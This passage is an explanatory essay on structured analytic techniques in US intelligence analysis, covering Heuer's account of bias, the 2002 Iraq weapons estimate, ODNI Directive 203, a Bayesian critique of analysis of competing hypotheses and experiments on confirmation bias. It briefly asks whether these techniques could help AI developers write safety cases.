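# Do structured analytic techniques reduce bias in intelligence analysis, and could they help AI developers judge risk?

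## What are structured analytic techniques, and why did intelligence agencies adopt them?

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures for reasoning about an intelligence question, meant to expose assumptions and limit bias. Richards Heuer, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), developed much of the thinking behind them in articles that the agency later republished as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). American agencies promoted the techniques strongly after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when searchers did not find the weapons the agencies had described. Introductory courses now teach them as basic skills. Most research on whether they work came after the agencies had adopted them.

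The question has begun to matter to companies that build advanced AI systems, which have to judge how dangerous their own products are from incomplete evidence and with a stake in the answer. A company may set out its judgment as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A procedure that reliably corrected intelligence analysts' judgments would be an obvious one for these companies to borrow.

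### The analyst's work and the three families of technique

Intelligence analysts answer questions for policymakers and commanders, warn them of dangers and monitor current events. They seldom have all the information they need, because adversaries hide their plans and sometimes plant false evidence, and much of the information they do get is ambiguous. For example, a government that recalls its diplomats and puts its forces on alert may intend war or may hope to prevent one, as the National Research Council pointed out in *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), its report on how the behavioural sciences could help the agencies. Traditionally, an analyst reads the reports, draws on years of knowledge of a country or a weapon, and writes down a conclusion. Readers see the conclusion and perhaps some of the evidence, but not the reasoning that connects them.

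With these techniques, analysts write those steps down. The standard public handbook, the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, sorts the techniques into diagnostic, contrarian and imaginative families. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA, issued a companion volume, also called *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), for its own analysts' courses.

Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments visible so that other people can check them. For example, an analyst worried about an invasion lists indicators, the things that would have to happen first (field hospitals near the border, cancelled leave, fuel moved forward), and checks the list every week. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for the analyst to decide later that a missing sign never mattered. Other diagnostic techniques include the key-assumptions check, which lists what must be true for a judgment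 to hold and asks what supports each item. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Contrarian techniques challenge a view that an office already holds. In devil's advocacy, one analyst builds the strongest case against the office's settled judgment, looking especially at evidence that colleagues set aside.

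Imaginative techniques widen the range of possibilities that analysts consider. In an alternative-futures exercise, a group picks two important but unpredictable forces, such as whether an army stays loyal and whether oil revenue holds up. Combining the two possible outcomes of each force gives four futures, and the group works out how each might come about. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, a former CIA officer who co-wrote a handbook of techniques with him, stressed that agencies do not treat these scenarios as predictions.

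The most commonly used techniques are brainstorming, key-assumptions checks, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and indicators, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND.

### Heuer's account of why analysts go wrong

Jack Davis, who practised, taught and wrote about analysis for four decades, described the earlier history in his introduction to Heuer's book. Sherman Kent, who helped run the board responsible for national estimates from 1950 to 1967, fought ideological bias and vague words for probability but wrote little about the limits of the mind. Robert Gates, head of analysis from 1982 to 1986, reviewed nearly every paper before publication and sent many back with demands for evidence. Standards rose, but Gates had given analysts few guidelines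 for meeting them, and some participants complained of much wasted effort. Douglas MacEachin, who took the same post in 1993, spent his weekends reading papers that the CIA had already published. He concluded that roughly a third of those meant to help policymakers contained no discernible argument and another third contained poor arguments. He told analysts to name the "linchpins" of a forecast, the assumptions it depended on, and nearly all of them took a course on the new standards in 1996 and 1997.

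Heuer supplied the psychology behind the techniques. Between 1978 and 1986 he read the experimental literature on how people judge from incomplete information and rewrote what seemed relevant for his colleagues. He argued that people interpret information through mental models that they build without noticing. These models form quickly and change slowly, and analysts tend to fit new reports into the model they already have when they should ask whether the reports cast doubt on it. The result is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weight or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes.

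More information does not necessarily correct it. In a study that Heuer retold, eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races, first with five items of information about each horse, then with ten, twenty and forty. Their accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose with each addition. Eight handicappers are weak evidence about intelligence analysts, but the National Research Council collected similar results from other fields. Experienced stock analysts often did little better than chance at picking profitable portfolios, and foreign policy specialists forecast political events little better than well-informed lay people. The Council attributed this partly to the lack of structure in such tasks and partly to vague forecasts, which let forecasters give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

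Heuer also thought that telling people about their biases was not enough. He compared a cognitive bias to an optical illusion, which still deceives a viewer who knows how it works. He was therefore interested in procedures, because analysts who cannot reliably monitor their own thinking can at least lay out their reasoning for colleagues to inspect.

Heuer wrote about errors that come from the mind's ordinary shortcuts, which he separated from bias caused by self-interest or an organisation's habits. An analyst may misread a report because nobody can hold forty facts in mind at once, or because a promotion depends on the reading. The second error is an example of motivated bias, which comes from wanting a particular conclusion. Optimism bias, which means judging good outcomes more likely, or bad ones less likely, than the evidence warrants, can have either cause. A builder who promises an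 early finish may have forgotten past delays or may want the contract. The distinction matters for the techniques built on Heuer's work because a written procedure helps someone who has overlooked something, but someone with a motive can complete every step and choose the entries that lead to the desired answer.

Heuer reported that his CIA colleagues first reacted to his proposals with anything from scepticism to hostility, although they usually judged the projects worthwhile afterwards. Analysts kept working much as before, saying they lacked time, and their managers changed their minds only after a public disaster.

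### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgment, on Iraq's weapons. They concluded that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme at about the time United Nations inspectors left in December 1998. But Saddam Hussein had ordered his stockpiles destroyed in 1991.

The best-known piece of nuclear evidence was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy in secret. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were a poor fit for that purpose. The tubes' dimensions matched those of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also thought rockets were the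 likelier use. Most agencies still took the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy did not, but it agreed on other grounds that the programme had restarted.

Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The attempted purchase was only weakly diagnostic, because a country building centrifuges would want such tubes and so would a country building rockets. The secrecy added little, since sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes for either purpose. An invented example shows how little an analyst should have learned. Suppose that 10 of 100 sanctioned states with a history like Iraq's run a secret enrichment programme. This 10% is the base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone considers evidence about the particular case. Suppose also that 9 of those 10 states try to buy high-strength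 tubes, and that 54 of the other 90 do so for rockets. Of the 63 states trying to buy tubes, 9 have a programme. Learning that a state is trying to buy tubes therefore raises the probability that it has a programme from 10% to about 14%. If only 3 of the 90 states without a programme tried to buy tubes, the same news would raise the probability to 75%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often it turns up when the favoured hypothesis is false, which an analyst absorbed in that hypothesis has little reason to check.

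Analysts made a similar mistake about Saddam Hussein's behaviour. He had obstructed inspectors even though it badly hurt him politically, and the scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that analysts believed no rational leader would do that without something to hide. But a ruler might also obstruct inspectors to make his neighbours fear weapons he no longer had.

Three official inquiries examined the failure. The US Senate's intelligence committee, reporting on 7 July 2004, blamed a collective presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It found that analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary signs, and that managers had not used existing means of challenging assumptions. A week later, a British committee under Lord Butler warned that earlier underestimates of Iraq had pushed assessors towards the worst case. It also found that readers thought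 "likely" and "probable" meant different degrees of confidence, while the writers had swapped the words for style. In March 2005, a US presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted in a RAND technical report.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, reviewed all three inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He found confirmation bias throughout the pre-war analysis and noted that nobody had commissioned red teams to attack the prevailing view, devil's advocates, or papers weighing competing explanations. These missing practices closely resemble structured analytic techniques. Jervis also accused the investigators of hindsight.

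The inquiries attributed the failure chiefly to errors of reasoning, so better analytic methods were the natural remedy. The Silberman-Robb commissioners reported that political pressure had not led analysts to alter their judgments. However, their terms of reference covered only the official intelligence agencies, not the small offices on the policy side of the Pentagon that had produced their own readings of the intelligence. If preference for a conclusion contributed more to the failure than the inquiries allowed, better methods would correct less of it.

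### What Congress and Directive 203 require

The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which also responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, has three sections that bear on analysis. None of them mentions a structured technique, even as amended to December 2025. Several later papers say the law made such techniques compulsory, but its text does not support that claim.

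Section 1017 comes closest to a mandate. It gives the Director of National Intelligence, a new post at the head of all the agencies, 180 days to set up a process and put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their information and conclusions "as appropriate". Congress added in brackets that this is commonly called red-team analysis. An agency could comply by asking a colleague to write a good dissent, with no set procedure, and the words "as appropriate" let it decide when to do so. The handbook also uses the name "red team analysis", but for one imaginative technique in which analysts try to think as an adversary would. That overlap may have encouraged the belief in a mandate.

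Section 1019 requires someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of politics, and that it meets the standards of proper "analytic tradecraft", a phrase the section does not define. Reviewers should check, among other things, whether a product separates evidence from assumptions and includes alternative analyses "where appropriate". Under section 1020, analysts can complain to a designated official about politicisation or lack of objectivity.

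The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) supplied the detail in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI first issued the directive on 21 June 2007 and replaced it with the present version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. According to the agencies' own summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director approved the standards again in June 2023. An April 2026 copy of the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes the directive.

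The directive goes further than the act. Analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", and they must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information. Products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, which ODNI calls particularly important where uncertainty is great or where an unlikely event would have large effects. When an assumption is the linchpin of an argument, a term MacEachin used two decades earlier, products should state it openly and explain what would follow if it proved false. Amendments added annual training in the standards. US analysts in 2026 must therefore use some deliberate method, but ODNI leaves the choice open, and an analyst may satisfy the directive without drawing up an ACH matrix.

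ODNI is more exact about probability. It requires "unlikely" to mean 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95 to 99%. These definitions directly address the confusion over wording that Butler had found.

ODNI also deals with motivated bias separately. One standard requires analysts to use techniques against bias, and another forbids them to let a preference for a policy influence their judgments. An ombuds supports the second standard. This senior official hears complaints in confidence and can open an inquiry, so protecting analysts from pressure does not depend on the techniques.

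The techniques spread through handbooks and classrooms. Artner and colleagues cite a senior DIA officer who said his agency trained all new analysts in four of them. The Marine Corps worked with RAND on 28 structured models and methods for battlefield questions.

### Adoption without tests

Agencies had a reasonable argument for adopting these techniques. Psychologists had documented the errors, and each technique targeted one or more of them. Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to avoid a proven problem in human thinking and also appears to succeed. The second condition is weak because the people best placed to say whether a technique appears to succeed are those who teach and use it, and Heuer's own work gave reasons to distrust their impression. A technique can also target the right error without reducing it.

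Heuer observed in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test structured analytic techniques systematically. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014 and found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or what difference they made. The few relevant studies were old and their results mixed. Use and effect are both hard to measure, partly because a reader of a finished paper often cannot tell whether its author ran an assumptions check, or whether the conclusion would have been the same without one.

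A National Research Council committee had already heard presentations in favour of wider use of structured techniques. It replied that the agencies should judge every method by its plausibility in light of basic science and by its performance in conditions as close as possible to those analysts face. Structured techniques could claim to meet the first test. The committee also noted that the agencies had made limited use of probability theory, statistics and decision analysis, which had been rigorously evaluated elsewhere.

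Experiments on the techniques measure different kinds of performance. Accuracy is how close a probability judgment comes to the truth, or to the correct calculated probability where there is one. In the invented case of the tubes, the correct figure is about 14%, so an analyst who answers 70% is about 56 points too high. Coherence is whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. If the same analyst gives 70% to "the programme has restarted" and 50% to "it has not", the two are incoherent because they add up to 120% instead of 100%. Changing the second figure to 30% makes them coherent, but the 70% is still about 56 points too high.

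Checking either one is much easier with numbers. The Council asked readers to imagine two mutually exclusive events, one "unlikely" and the other an "even chance", and to say how worried they should be about all other possibilities. Even with the probability ranges ODNI later assigned to these terms, the chance that neither event happens could be anywhere from 0 to 35%.

Experimenters usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If analysts who use a technique average 55 points on a test and others average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

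The agencies' own quality reviews do not supply such figures. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products a year against its standards, one of which is that analysts make accurate judgments. Yet Artner and colleagues found that reviewers did not examine whether the techniques worked and made no attempt to assess accuracy. The researchers warned that the techniques were unlikely to help if they turned into box-checking. Analysts would then carry out and record a technique without letting it affect the judgment it was meant to test. A reviewer who checks only that a paper discusses alternatives cannot tell whether this has happened.

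## How does analysis of competing hypotheses work, and is its scoring sound?

Most structured techniques end in a list or a discussion, but analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ends in a score, so its logic can be checked against probability theory. Heuer believed that most analysts picked the answer that seemed most likely, compared the reports with it, and stopped once the fit looked good enough. The same reports often fitted other answers just as well. He devised ACH to make analysts weigh every explanation at once, so that they would notice this. Few people can keep five explanations and thirty reports in mind, so he put them in a table.

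### The eight steps

Heuer illustrates the method by asking whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He invented the evidence for this example.

In step 1 the analyst lists the possible answers, or hypotheses, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds. The hypotheses should exclude one another and, as far as possible, cover every case. Heuer thought more than seven would be unmanageable. He allowed an analyst to drop a hypothesis at this stage only if there was positive evidence against it, because a lack of evidence for it may mean only that an adversary is hiding something. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US agencies had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer argued that an ACH exercise would certainly have included the hypothesis that India was concealing its preparations. But he was writing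 after the tests, and step 1 works only if somebody thinks of the right hypothesis.

In step 2, the analyst lists the evidence, broadly defined to include their own assumptions about how the adversary behaves and expected events that have not happened. When an analyst is judging whether an army is about to attack, the preparations it has not made may be more informative than the ones it has.

In step 3 the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. In the Iraqi example, Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation fits every hypothesis, since he might say one thing and do the other. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more probable if Iraq is planning something, so they are diagnostic. Heuer compared evidence that fits every hypothesis to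 a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

Heuer let analysts fill the cells with pluses and minuses or with letters. Later versions use numbers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent).

In step 4 the analyst rewords hypotheses, merges any that the evidence cannot separate, and deletes rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, keeping a separate record of the deleted rows. In step 5 the analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the smallest total ranks as the most likely.

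The last three steps use the ranking. In step 6 the analyst finds the few items of evidence on which the result depends and asks what would follow if they were wrong, misread or planted. In step 7 the analyst reports how likely each hypothesis is, not only the top-ranked one. In step 8 the analyst names future events that would change the ranking, which makes those events harder to explain away if they happen.

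### Why only the minuses count

Heuer gave a logical reason and a psychological one for this unusual rule. The logical reason is that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may also fit other hypotheses, but a single incompatible fact may be enough to reject it. He added that an analyst can list plenty of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis.

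The psychological reason came from an experiment in which Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and hearing whether each one fitted. Most guessed something like "ascending even numbers" and proposed more ascending even numbers, which always fitted. The real rule was any three ascending numbers. Only 6 of 29 people were right the first time they announced an answer, and none of 51 were in a repetition by other researchers. They would have learned more from trying 3, 5, 7 once than from several even sequences, because 3, 5, 7 fits the real rule but not their guess. Heuer wanted analysts to look for evidence that could disprove their hypotheses in the same way.

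That is a good reason to search for contrary evidence, but a weaker one for discarding favourable evidence once an analyst has it. Mandel and colleagues illustrate the problem with five items of evidence, rated {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for hypothesis A and {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for hypothesis B. Four items strongly fit A, and only one weakly fits B. But because only the negative ratings count, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the method favours B.

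They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper's argument concerned universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Most intelligence questions concern particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can rarely settle them. Heuer himself wrote that evidence in intelligence usually has only a probabilistic relationship to the hypotheses, so an analyst can seldom eliminate one entirely. He thought this weakened conclusions reached by elimination but did not justify a strategy of confirmation. Analysts can instead weigh the evidence on both sides, and probability theory provides a rule for doing so.

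### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. For each hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses.

P(H) is the probability the hypothesis had beforehand, such as a base rate. P(E given H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For two hypotheses, the formula can be shortened so that the final odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second. In the invented aluminium tubes example, starting odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%) give final odds of 1.5 to 9, or the same 14%.

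Applying the rule to hypotheses A and B requires a probability for each rating. Suppose that +2 means the evidence would appear 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true, +1 means 75%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 25% and −2 means 10%. If the five items are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance of seeing all five is about 6.6% under A and 2.3% under B. If A and B were equally probable at the start and are the only possibilities, A is now about 74% probable, but ACH ranks B above A.

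The result depends on how strongly the one contrary item counts against A. If its probability under A were 1% instead of 10%, B would be ahead, at about 78%. B overtakes A when that probability falls below about 3.6%, so Heuer's rule gives the right answer here only when the contrary evidence comes close to refuting A.

Adding scores is sound in principle, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If a logarithmic scale gives a 10% probability a score of −2, it gives 25% about −1.2, 50% about −0.6, 75% about −0.25 and 90% about −0.1. ACH's −2 and −1 are tolerable roundings at the bottom of that scale. The serious error is in the middle, where a neutral rating should lower a hypothesis's score by 0.6 but leaves it unchanged.

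Counting minuses favours vague hypotheses, which predict little and so collect few of them. Suppose inspectors search a country and find no weapons. An analyst will probably rate this as consistent with both "there are no weapons" and "the weapons are well hidden", and may delete the row because it doesn't seem to distinguish between them. But if inspectors would find nothing 95% of the time when there are no weapons, and 50% of the time when there are hidden ones, the empty search favours "no weapons" by almost two to one. Several empty searches in different places would add up to a strong case, but the score would include none of them.

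### Four tribes and twelve clues

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, using a problem whose answer can be calculated. The fictional region of Zuma has four tribes: Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). A government has captured an inhabitant at random and given him a truth serum, so analysts need not worry about lies. They receive twelve facts about him, along with the percentage of each tribe that shares each characteristic, and must judge which tribe he belongs to.

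Each figure below is the probability that a member of the tribe would match the prisoner on that clue. Where a row has two clues, the figure applies to each separately.

| Clue about the prisoner | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40; practises no religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media; not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Speaks Zebin; not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
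| Employed; not of high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| No political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing; not fair-skinned | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Multiplying the twelve figures for a tribe gives the chance that one of its members would match the prisoner on everything. This chance is tiny for all four tribes, as it would be for any detailed description, and only the comparison between them matters. Multiplying each chance by the tribe's share of the population, then scaling the four results to add up to 100%, gives the probability that the prisoner belongs to each tribe.

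| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members matching all twelve clues, per million | 9.3 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability, by Bayes' rule | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Probability if the tribes were equally large | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| ACH score | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The prisoner is most probably a Conda, at 46%, and least probably an Acanda, at 8%. If the four tribes were equally large, Acanda would be the most probable, at 36%. The clues fit Acanda slightly better than Conda, but there are six Condas in Zuma for every Acanda. An analyst who looks only at how well the clues fit will therefore rank the least probable tribe first.

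The eight steps don't include asking how large the tribes are. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when, as here, the hypotheses start out far from equally probable. An analyst could add a row for tribe size without changing the method, since Heuer defines evidence broadly. But the analyst has to think of adding it, and in the trial the analysts trained in ACH used the base rates less often than the untrained ones did.

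The last line of the table comes from scoring a probability of 10% as −2, 25% as −1, and 40% or more as zero or higher. All four tribes then tie at −7. Other reasonable choices break the tie differently. If 40% counts as mildly inconsistent, Dengo drops to last place at −9, although it is the second most probable tribe. An analyst might instead delete the clues about employment and social status because they look unlikely for every tribe. Conda and Dengo would then share first place at −3. This ranking is better, but deleting the clues is a mistake, because each is two and a half times as probable for an Acanda or a Bango as for a Conda or a Dengo.

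### What the ratings mean

The instructions for the matrix do not define "consistent". Mandel and colleagues list several meanings an analyst might give it, including how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and a feeling that the evidence resembles the hypothesis. The two probabilities can differ widely. Ninety per cent of Condas are under 40, but only 39% of the people under 40 in Zuma are Condas, because there are so many young Dengos. An analyst thinking of the first figure would enter +2 for a young prisoner, and one thinking of the second might well enter 0.

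Two analysts who agree on the meaning can still disagree about where −1 ends and −2 begins. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against one hypothesis and that three items count more heavily against another. All three give the first hypothesis −5. The analyst who uses −2 freely gives the second −6 and ranks it lower. The one who rarely uses −2 gives it −3 and ranks it higher, and the one in between gives it −5, a tie. (The paper prints the two opposite verdicts the wrong way round, which does not affect the point.) The analysts agree about the evidence, but an outside reader comparing their matrices would conclude that they did not.

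Official handbooks add further versions of ACH. According to Dhami and colleagues, analysts following a British defence intelligence manual score each cell from 0 to 4 by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This question is clearer than Heuer's, which asks whether the evidence is "consistent" with the hypothesis. But the scoring is almost the reverse of his, since favourable evidence now decides the ranking, even though analysts trained on either version would say they were using ACH.

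Correlated evidence causes a different error. Three newspaper reports that all rely on one informant are worth little more than one report, but they fill three rows, so any minus counts three times. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that ACH gives analysts no guidance on how to divide evidence into items or how to treat items that depend on one another. In an earlier experiment they ran with a colleague, people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent, and did so more strongly when the overlap was more obvious.

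The tribe problem shows how much this can matter. The 46% for Conda assumes that the clues are independent within each tribe, which Mandel and colleagues call reasonable but the problem does not require. The percentages also allow the people under 40 in every tribe to be exactly the people who practise no religion. Those two clues would then be a single clue, and counting it once makes Bango the most probable tribe, at 47%, and drops Conda to 16%. A careless user of Bayes' rule would also count the clue twice, but applying the rule correctly avoids this by using the probability of the second clue given the first, whereas ACH treats every row separately.

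Karvetski and Mandel also object that ACH produces no probabilities, so analysts can't check that they add up to 100%. An analyst who must write "likely" or "unlikely" in a finished report, under ODNI's numerical definitions, has to translate a column total into a probability by intuition. In Zuma, a ranking alone would not show that the top-ranked tribe has only a "roughly even chance", at 46%, and that the prisoner more probably belongs to some other tribe.

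Heuer would have answered some of this by saying that critics take the arithmetic too seriously. He called the count of minuses a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If an analyst disagreed with the result, he said, the matrix must lack something that was influencing the analyst's thinking, and the analyst should add it. This advice makes a bad score less dangerous but also makes a good one less useful, because an analyst can keep adding rows until the matrix agrees with an existing opinion, which documents the opinion without testing it.

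### What ACH gets right, and how to repair it

The rows of the matrix are much sounder than the column totals. In step 3 the analyst asks whether an item of evidence fits one hypothesis better than another, which is an informal version of the ratio in Bayes' rule. An analyst who had done this for the aluminium tubes would have had to fill in the cells for both "rockets" and "centrifuges", and would have seen that the purchase did little to distinguish between them. Heuer advised analysts tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see such evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is a question about P(E given H). In the British trial, analysts using ACH judged the usefulness of the clues better than the others did, but their final probabilities were no better.

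Heuer's own book contains most of what is needed to fix the scoring. He suggested that analysts might sometimes replace the pluses and minuses with numerical probabilities, estimating for each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who did that, added a starting probability for each hypothesis and multiplied down the columns would be using Bayes' rule. Heuer offered the numbers only as an optional refinement and did not include the starting probabilities.

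A matrix of this kind can keep its verbal labels if each one stands for a fixed probability. Henry Small (2023), in *Bayesian history of science*, used a five-step scale of this sort, from strongly consistent to strongly inconsistent, to compare four models of the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick considered in the early 1950s. The starting probability of each model depends on how well the earlier ones did. The double helix comes out far more probable than its predecessors. Small assigned the probabilities by hand, knowing which model had turned out to be right, so the example demonstrates the arithmetic but doesn't prove that the method would have identified the right model in 1953.

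Analysts may object, with some reason, that they seldom have percentages like those for Zuma and that invented numbers give a false air of precision. But a rating of −2 is also an invented number, and its meaning is unstated. Rough figures are also often enough. Given the twelve clues, Conda remains more likely than Acanda as long as Acanda's population is less than about nine-tenths of Conda's, and an analyst could be sure of that knowing only that Acanda was a small tribe. When the answer does depend on an uncertain figure, analysts can find this out by trying several values, which is a more exact form of Heuer's step 6.

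A table alone can't properly account for correlated evidence, so some researchers have proposed combining ACH with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows show which facts depend on which others, and probabilities attached to the arrows show how strongly. In such a diagram, three reports from one informant are all linked to that informant's reliability, which is counted only once. This method takes more work, because the analyst has to estimate the strength of each link.

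Another proposal, Arg-ACH, adds argumentation schemes to the matrix. These prompt analysts to state their conclusions and premises, and to answer critical questions about each argument. That would help with undefined ratings, because a colleague could see why a cell contains −2. In a study of 20 students summarised by Dhami and colleagues, those using Arg-ACH searched more completely, stated more of their assumptions and reasoned in a more repeatable way than those using ordinary ACH. Dhami and colleagues doubt that this would make the conclusions more accurate, and Arg-ACH does not supply the missing base rates.

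## Does analysis of competing hypotheses reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against a hypothesis is a poor way to score it, but he also meant the rule to counter confirmation bias. ACH could still help if rating every report against every hypothesis made analysts take contrary evidence more seriously. Researchers have tested this since 2004 on analysts, students, engineers and psychologists. The clearest reduction in confirmation bias came in one of the earliest experiments, and only among participants who had never worked as analysts.

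### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Most laboratory work on confirmation bias uses puzzles like Wason's number sequences, with fewer than ten pieces of information. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, wanted a task closer to an analyst's work. They gave 24 employees of a research company sixty items of evidence about a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the American battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three possible causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark of static electricity, or the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others. Nobody has settled the question, and each explanation had real evidence behind it.

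The participants read the evidence in four rounds of fifteen items. After each round they divided 100 points among the three causes by how likely each seemed. The researchers randomly picked twelve people to use ACH, who worked through a tutorial and then filled in a matrix as they read, rating each item from −2 to +2 against each cause. The other twelve read the evidence without ACH and rated the items at the end.

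An impartial reader should rate a new report the same way whatever they believed beforehand. The researchers therefore measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause after one round and their ratings of the next round's evidence for that cause. A correlation of 0 would mean earlier belief had no bearing on the ratings, and 1 would mean the two rose and fell together exactly.

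The correlation was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it. This difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large more than 5% of the time. Twelve participants had worked in intelligence analysis, for a median of nine and a half years, and 12 had not. Among the inexperienced, the correlation was 0.77 for the five who worked unaided and 0.19 for the seven who used ACH. Among the experienced, it was 0.18 for the seven who worked unaided and 0.30 for the five who used ACH, which was not a significant difference.

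The drop from 0.77 to 0.19 is large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The researchers did not design the experiment around this comparison. They had not chosen participants for their experience, and they called the presence of so many analysts fortuitous. Their significance test also treated nine observations from each person as if they came from nine people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

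The experiment is more informative about how the bias worked. The researchers had rated every item in advance, so they could tell when a participant read evidence against a cause as evidence for it, or the reverse. This happened in only 14 of 984 ratings. Participants usually recognised contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. For example, they might give +2 to an item supporting their favourite cause and +1 or 0 to an equally good item supporting a rival. This is a problem for ACH, because the matrix makes analysts write down contrary evidence, which these participants already noticed, but leaves them to judge how much weight it deserves.

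ACH did change how people misread neutral items. Participants without the technique mostly mistook them for supporting evidence (61 of 78 errors), while those using it mistook them for supporting and opposing evidence about equally often (53 of 101 errors were in favour). But people made these errors about causes they doubted as well as the one they preferred, so the researchers did not count them as confirmation bias.

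The researchers also looked for anchoring, a reluctance to move from an early judgment. They arranged the evidence so that the ramming and the planted device looked strongest early on, but friction had the least evidence against it by the end. After all sixty items, both groups still gave the most points to ramming, an average of 36 with ACH and 43 without. Friction rose from 23 points to 32 in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers called the evidence on anchoring weak, because participants may reasonably have disagreed with them about which cause the items favoured.

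The team published the same 24-person experiment in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. Reviewers cite it under both names.

### Small groups and a disguised Iraqi case

Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Convertino and others had nine groups of three students work remotely with a shared version of ACH. The evidence favoured one hypothesis at first and later balanced out. Every group showed confirmation bias. Members kept believing the early favourite and gave more weight to the evidence for it. Groups whose members began with similar beliefs were more biased than mixed groups. Since all nine groups used ACH, the experiment cannot show whether ACH reduced the bias. It does show that sharing a matrix is not enough to remove the bias, and it suggests that choosing colleagues who disagree may help.

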